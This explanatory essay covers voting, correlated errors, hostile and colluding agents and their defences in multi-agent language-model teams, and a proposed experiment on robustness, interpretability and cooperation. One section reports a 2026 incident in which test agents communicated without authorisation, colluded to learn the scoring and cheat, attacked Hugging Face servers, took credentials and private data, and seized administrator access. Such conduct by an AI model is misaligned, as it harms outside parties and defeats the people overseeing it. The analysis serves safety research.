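Suppose each agent correctly judges whether a complaint is genuine 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five agents are right, which has a probability of

$$10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94.$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. The table shows how much of this benefit remains when some agents are bad or when agents make the same errors.

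| Team of five | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 94% |
| One member always wrong, the rest independent | 82% |
| Two members always wrong, the rest independent | 51% |
| All five make the same errors | 80% |

If one of the five agents is bad, three of the other four must be right for the team to reach a correct majority. If two are bad, all three others must be right, and the team does much worse than a single agent. If the agents share all their errors, the clinic pays for five agents but gets decisions no more accurate than one agent's.

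So voting needs independent errors and few bad members. A way to discount bad members also helps. If the clinic knew which two agents were always wrong and ignored them, the majority of the remaining three would be right 90% of the time.

Partly shared errors can be worse than fully shared ones. Suppose each of five agents has a 60% chance of falling for a certain kind of forgery. If they judge it independently, the majority falls for it 68% of the time, because voting amplifies whatever most members tend to do.

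### Do different models make different mistakes?

One way to seek independent errors is to use models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

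Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. A team made up of each company's best model may therefore share more errors than its mix of companies suggests.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can look right to any reader, and a mistake in the answer key makes models that answered correctly look as if they share an error. Answer-key mistakes would affect the best models most, since they have the fewest real errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible reasons that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared confident errors. In that small, exploratory comparison, all four models got six of 46 difficult science questions wrong.

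*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement: models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper concludes that majority voting doesn't help. But a user would have to know in advance which model was best, and the vote may still have been more accurate than a typical model in the group.

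At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as evidence that the group "knows" the answers. This evidence is weak, because on questions with four options, fifteen models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

A group's robustness can depend heavily on which models are in it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. Two independent agents that are each right 80% of the time would score at most 0.11, since both would be wrong in 4% of cases and at least one in 36%. On a set of difficult science questions, four example pairs of language models scored between 0.021 and 0.465. A pair can also score high because both models are often wrong,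 so the paper compares each pair with a baseline that accounts for their error rates.

Shared errors also weaken cross-checking, in which one model reviews another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. If the clinic's auditing agent misreads a delivery note the same way the purchasing agent did, it will approve the mistake.

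### Discussion with hostile teammates

Agents can also debate a question, reading one another's arguments and revising their answers before they vote. An agent that notices a forged signature can then persuade four others that missed it and would otherwise have outvoted it. But a wrong argument can spread the same way, and once agents have copied one another, their errors are no longer independent.

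Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested teams in which most members were hostile. Two of the five agents answered honestly, and the other three had instructions to introduce subtle errors. The system learns whom to discount by giving each agent a credibility score $c$, which it updates after every question:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}}\,(1 + \eta\, s\, r).$$

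Here $s$ is how much the agent contributed to the team's answer, $r$ is a reward from $-1$ for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.2$, an agent's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.44 if it made a contribution of 0.6 to a misleading answer. A coordinating model then combines the agents' answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5 agents from 65% to 75.5%. The accuracy of a team of smaller Llama 3.2 agents, arranged in a chain, rose from 23% to 43%. In both cases, the lower figure is for the same kind of coordinator without the scores. The paper claims gains of 6 to 30 percentage points for every model and task, but its results include a loss of 7 points for one Mistral team on open-ended research questions.

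Plain majority voting did even better than credibility scoring on GSM8K. It could succeed with three hostile agents out of five because the hostile agents sometimes switched to the right answer after talking to the honest ones. These attackers were therefore much less dangerous than the always-wrong members in the voting example. On multiple-choice questions in maths and statistics, credibility scoring did best. Its accuracy stayed at about 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, compared with 25% for random guessing.

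The scores also depend on the quality of the judge that assigns them. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini as the judge, a stronger model than any of the agents. Replacing it with the small Llama model cut the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a stronger judge is available, it might be better to give it the task directly. Their results show that credibility scores can recover some of the accuracy lost to hostile members, but this doesn't make the team better than the best single model the user could have chosen.

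One small test addresses more directly whether an agent does better in a group. On 50 programming tasks, a Llama agent's accuracy fell from 32% to 16% after it talked to its teammates. Credibility scoring didn't reverse the drop, partly because the judge was poor at assessing code.

Results from GSM8K also suggest that discussion can make teams less accurate. Without credibility scores, Llama teams that never talked got 54% of the problems right, compared with 39.5% for teams that talked in random pairs and 23% for teams in the chain. However, the teams that didn't talk also combined their answers differently, and on a harder set of maths problems they scored between the other two.

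### Attackers that support one another

Hostile agents can cooperate too. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied teams of five agents, two of which tried to make the group choose a particular wrong answer. The agents discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. The two attackers acted independently in one version and took account of each other's arguments in the other. Since three votes are a majority, the attackers needed to persuade only one of the three honest agents.

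The researchers used 400 questions from each of three sets, which tested general knowledge, common sense and logic. The table gives the share of questions that the team of AI systems answered correctly, averaged over the three sets.

| Model used for all agents | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers | Cooperating attackers, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 59.4% | 56.2% | 80.6% |
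| GPT-5-Nano | 29.5% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18.1% | 16.9% | 67.9% |

Across all three models, cooperation between the attackers lowered accuracy from 35.67% to 30.33%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5-Nano, and the effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to zero. The comparison measures only what the attackers gained by cooperating. The total damage from having two attackers in the team could be much larger. The models are well behind current ones. Newer models might be harder to mislead, but they would also make more persuasive attackers.

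The defence uses a language model to check each sentence that an agent writes. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the model's confidence in each error it finds, so two sentences flagged as false with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 1.3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system corrects the false statements before other agents read them and excludes the agent from the final vote. Across both kinds of attack, the defence raised accuracy by an average of 36.76 percentage points and used about twice as many tokens.

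Correcting the messages mattered more than excluding the attackers' votes. With GPT-5-Nano and cooperating attackers, the full defence raised accuracy on the common-sense questions from 8% to 59.5%. Accuracy was 50.25% when suspected agents kept their votes, but 16.5% when the system didn't correct their messages. The attackers may have persuaded an honest agent before the vote, and excluding the attackers' votes doesn't undo that.

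Like credibility scoring, this defence relies on a checker that the attackers don't control. The checker identified more than 70% of the attackers, but that figure doesn't count honest agents it wrongly flagged. If the checker shares a misconception with the attackers, it may let their false statements through or even replace a true statement with a false one. A fair test would compare the team with the checker answering the questions alone.

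### When one agent's failure spreads

Voting protects a team because several members have to fail before the team does. When agents search for something and share what they find, a single failure can be enough. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way around a restriction. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%.$$

Only one or two of the agents are likely to get around it if they work alone, but all 1,200 can if they share their discoveries.

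Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep most of them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by outside researchers who examined the records at OpenAI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

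OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training its most advanced models. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

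The agents cooperated at the expense of the people running the test, which makes this a case of collusion. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. It's less clear how much the cooperation contributed to the damage. OpenAI says that pooling their work made the agents much more capable than any one of them might have been alone. METR agrees that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined.

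Cooperation also wasn't the only cause. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and had started looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It also found that earlier training had rewarded some cheating, and the tests ran without the safeguards and monitoring that it uses elsewhere. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These findings suggest that cooperation did more to increase the scale of the failure than to start it. Testing that would require running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a way to communicate.

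The agents clearly influenced one another. One recognised that a step was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted an approval and a deadline. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. Still, METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack. Persuasion may not explain all of this, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same model and so were likely to respond to the same opportunity in the same way.

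Training for cooperation may have contributed too. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a task, and it believes the unauthorised communication began when agents carried this behaviour over to tasks where it wasn't allowed. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation comes only from OpenAI. If it is right, training agents to cooperate made them less robust in another respect, because they stopped keeping to their own tasks when they could communicate. OpenAI is now developing training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It will be difficult to do this without also making them ignore a teammate that has noticed a real mistake.

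## Do the pairwise links add up when all three are sought together?

Robust systems don't necessarily cooperate more, even if there are strong tendencies for robust systems to be easier to interpret and for interpretable systems to cooperate more. A developer who wants agents with all three properties therefore can't assume that the favourable links between them will outweigh the conflicts.

### Two links don't guarantee a third

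Suppose researchers scored many systems on all three properties. They found a correlation of 0.6 between robustness and interpretability, and another of 0.6 between interpretability and cooperation. These numbers are invented, but they would be impressive results. If every score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then

$$R = 0.6\,I + 0.8\,u, \qquad C = 0.6\,I + 0.8\,v,$$

where $R$, $I$ and $C$ are the scores for robustness, interpretability and cooperation. The terms $u$ and $v$ are the parts of robustness and cooperation that are uncorrelated with interpretability. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $v$, the correlation between robustness and cooperation is

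$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8\,\rho = 0.36 + 0.64\,\rho.$$

Since $\rho$ can range from $-1$ to 1, the result can range from $-0.28$ to 1. A negative $\rho$ is easy to imagine. For example, a purchasing agent that refuses to deal with unfamiliar sellers is hard to cheat but uncooperative, however clearly it explains itself. Two equal correlations guarantee a positive third only if both are above about 0.71.

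Even if the pairwise links are causal, they may not add up. Adversarial training might make the agent's reasons clearer, which might persuade some sellers to trade, but the same training could make the agent reject so many honest offers that it trades less overall. Detecting this would require measuring cooperation before and after the training.

The calculation also assumes that "interpretability" means the same thing in both correlations. But it mostly means clear gradients in the experiments on adversarial training and readable source code in the theorems on program equilibrium. A seller's agent can't use a sparse saliency map for a delivery photo to work out whether the clinic will pay. "Robustness" also changes meaning: in the experiments it is resistance to small changes in pixels, and in the theorems it is resistance to partners that cheat.

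To join the two links, someone would have to show that adversarial training makes a network readable to another agent. Elimadi found smaller circuits in robust copies of GPT-2 Small, which is a step toward this, but didn't test whether a partner could use them.

### Steering a model towards cooperation

The closest thing to a joint test is *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (Chojnacki, 2025), which uses interpretable features to change how a language model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper presents the game as a choice between two investments. If both players choose "project green", each earns \$5, and if both choose "project blue", each earns \$3. If only one player chooses blue, that player earns \$7 and the other earns nothing, so blue is defection.

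The experiment had four steps:

1. Write a prompt for each possible history of three rounds. Each round has four outcomes, so there are $4^3 = 64$ histories.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active somewhere in the prompt. In Gemma-2B, a small language model, this left 2,339 of 16,384 features.
3. Add one feature's direction $d$ to the activations $x$ at one layer, so that they become $x + \omega d$. A positive $\omega$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.
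4. Read off the probability that the model's next word is "blue", and average it over the 64 histories.

Pushing the model too strongly makes it answer with words unrelated to the game, so Chojnacki chose strengths at which its answer was still "green" or "blue" nearly all the time. The table gives the average probability of defection for some of the features.

| Feature | Model | Steered one way | Steered the other way |
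|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad faith | LLaMA3 8B | 47% | 75% |
| Environment | LLaMA3 8B | 42% | 95% |
| Sacrifice | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| Trust | Gemma-2B | 47% | 50% |

According to the paper's summary, steering with the good-faith feature lowers defection by 28 percentage points, but that figure is the gap between the two directions of steering. LLaMA3 defected about 70% of the time without steering, and a developer using the feature would lower that rate by about 23 points.

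The feature labels are also a poor guide to what steering does. Steering the "trust" feature had little effect, although trust seems central to the game. Chojnacki's main text reports that adding the good-faith feature reduced defection, but the appendix reports that subtracting it did. We can't tell from the label which is right, because the feature responds to mentions of both good and bad faith. The environment feature may have worked only because people associate the environment with the word "green". Swapping the two colours would have tested this, but the paper reports no such test.

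Chojnacki didn't test the effect against an adversary. The partner's moves were fixed in advance and the model made only one choice, so no partner could learn to take advantage of it. The average defection rate of 47% also doesn't show whether the steered model was careful, because it is compatible with both tit-for-tat and tossing a coin. Tit-for-tat would defect in exactly half of the 64 histories, those in which the partner's last move was a defection, and an agent that tossed a coin would defect in about half. The probability of defection changed fairly steadily with the strength of steering in every history, so the model probably also became more forgiving towards partners that had always defected, which would make it easier to exploit.

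The method is also untested in other settings. Chojnacki suggests that it could generalise to software on people's devices and to robots, but the steering experiments used only this game. They tested interpretability as a tool for changing cooperation and did not cover robustness.

Testing cooperative agents against exploiters isn't hard. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a method called Advantage Alignment. They earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against one that always defected. In a bargaining game, they also avoided exploitation by other trained agents. The experiment covers cooperation and robustness to exploiters, but not whether anyone could understand the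 agents.

### Measuring two properties at once

Several studies from 2026 changed a model or its situation and measured more than one property. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) recorded both a small Qwen model's choices and its justifications for them. They took the average difference between the model's activations on altruistic and selfish answers to moral dilemmas, and added it to the model's activations during games. When the model could give away any part of \$100, this steering raised the average gift from \$15 to \$55. Its justifications also changed, with fewer mentions of "utility" and more of kindness.

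Steering with a similar vector for forgiveness made the model's justifications sound more forgiving in every game, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. When deciding how much to entrust to a partner that had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around \$30. So an intervention meant to make a model more cooperative made its explanations a worse guide to its behaviour. The evidence comes from one small model, and another language model rated the justifications.

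Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of cooperation inside Llama-3-8B. They found a single direction in its activations that could shift the model from certain defection to nearly certain cooperation. They also translated each layer's activations into a provisional answer. The probability of cooperation was 95% at the second-to-last layer, but the last layer lowered it to 39%, so a developer who stopped reading one layer early would have expected the wrong move.

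The researchers then changed the wording of the game. Three larger models always cooperated when asked for an immediate answer, and they kept doing so when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs. When neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", the models no longer always cooperated and the internal pattern disappeared, so their apparent cooperative disposition was largely a reaction to the wording. The stability under rescaled payoffs may not be general, because *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the size of the payoffs affected cooperation, by amounts that varied with the model and the language.

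In matches of fifty rounds, the larger models sustained cooperation with one another but stopped when they met Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion, but it is also how a conditional cooperator should respond. A falling cooperation rate can therefore mean either that cooperation is fragile or that the agent is protecting itself, and researchers must measure what the defector earns to tell which.

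*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gives the clearest sign that the three properties interact. It tracked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's beliefs about its partner as the model reasoned. The model tended to cooperate when it recognised that its partner played tit-for-tat, and to defect when it recognised that its partner always cooperated. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining twenty-three. So being understood helped a partner that could retaliate and harmed one that couldn't. A study of interpretability and cooperation that ignored robustness could therefore find a positive or a negative link, depending on which partners it included. However, the paper mostly reports correlations, and it varied the partner's strategy rather than how readable the partner was.

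In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), openness about behaviour seemed to support both cooperation and robustness. Language-model agents published reports on one another and gradually stopped cooperating with an agent that always defected. The researchers also added two colluding attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused honest agents. With most of the models tested, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared reports from different sources. But the reports were closer to a reputation system than to an interpretable network, since they showed what an agent had done, not how it decided. Weaker models also sometimes lied in them.

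### Catalogues of interactions

Two surveys have tried to collect interactions between desirable properties more systematically. Cresswell considers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty. In each of the ten possible pairs, he looks for ways each property could harm the other, usually using one representative technique per property.

His example of robustness harming explainability is adversarial training on data other than images, where robust features needn't match anything people perceive and explanations can become less faithful. For the reverse effect, he points to attacks on explanations, including those that fool LIME. These weaknesses are real, but they are in the explanations. Adding a fragile saliency map to a classifier gives an attacker something new to manipulate without making the classifier's predictions easier to change.

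Cresswell deliberately leaves out helpful interactions and calls this a risk management viewpoint. This makes sense for a developer who wants a list of things to check, but it is weaker support for his conclusion that harmful interactions are pervasive, which he bases on finding one in every direction. In a large literature, a determined search could find a harmful example for each pair even if most interactions were harmless. A search for helpful examples would probably succeed for many pairs too, including robustness and explainability, which Liu and colleagues called accordant.

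An earlier survey, *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023), is more even-handed. It describes ten interactions among six properties, including some that are helpful and some that depend on the circumstances. It lists both robustness and explainability but doesn't describe an interaction between them. It treats transparency separately from explainability, defining it as disclosing how a system was built or that someone is dealing with a machine. Disclosure can help attackers, though critics of secrecy argue that hiding a system's design is poor protection. Sanderson and colleagues suggest revealing more to parties that have earned more trust.

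Their survey has only one entry on three properties, which is that transparency can harm both privacy and robustness, and they call for more work on such interactions. That entry amounts to two pairwise harms with the same cause. Cresswell also cites only a few papers that go beyond pairs. Neither survey includes cooperation.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

Having models play more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma probably wouldn't settle the question. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons. Behaviour in simple games may not predict behaviour in complicated settings, and in complicated games it is hard to tell cooperation from general reasoning ability. Language models react to irrelevant wording, and their training data probably included the famous games. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test. And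 a model that isn't good at pursuing its own goals may cooperate by mistake, which would give false reassurance about more capable successors.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying specific properties of agents. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent shows each property across many different tasks, then study how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. The properties include how easily others can exploit an agent, whether it keeps commitments that put it at a disadvantage, whether it responds consistently to games with the same structure, and whether it can share or protect private information. A missing or badly defined property could undermine the results.

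This approach suggests a test of all three properties. Researchers would start with one model and apply three kinds of training, separately and in every combination: training against manipulation, training to be readable, and training to cooperate. Each is either present or absent, which gives $2^3 = 8$ versions. All eight would need the same amount of training data and computing power, with ordinary training making up the difference. The researchers would then measure the same things in every version:

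| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Robustness to exploiters | How much a seller trained to exploit that version earns beyond a fair price |
| Interpretability to partners | How much better a partner predicts the agent's choices in new situations when it can read the agent's code or reasons as well as its past moves |
| Cooperation with strangers | How much of the possible joint gain the agent achieves with honest partners it hasn't met |

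The pairwise studies don't test interventions in combination. Suppose the untrained agent completes 60% of worthwhile deals with honest strangers. Cooperation training alone raises this to 80%, and training against manipulation alone raises it to 65%. If the effects added up, both together would give 85%. A result of 70% would mean that the two kinds of training interfere with each other, which no study of a single intervention could detect.

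Each property has to mean the same thing throughout. If the reader is a seller's agent in one comparison and the clinic's manager in another, the test repeats the shift in meaning that weakens the existing evidence. But the wording, payoff scale and action names should vary, so that a reaction to one word isn't counted as cooperation. A separate test of whether the agent understands the task would help rule out cooperation by mistake.

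If the researchers use steering to change the agent, they should also try asking it for the behaviour they want. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, found that steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model often changed its behaviour more than a basic prompt did. The advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The measurements also need care, because a selfish agent would look altruistic in the paper's test of altruism. The agent had to accept or reject its share of 100 tokens, and rejecting left both players with nothing, so accepting served the agent's own interest as well as its partner's.

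Simulated interactions would still be useful for checking predictions. After measuring the eight versions on separate tasks, the researchers could predict which would get the clinic its chairs at a fair price, then run the negotiations with sellers that none of the versions had encountered. Training each version five times would take forty runs at one model size. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment at other sizes, because the effect of adversarial training on a network's features can depend on the network's width.
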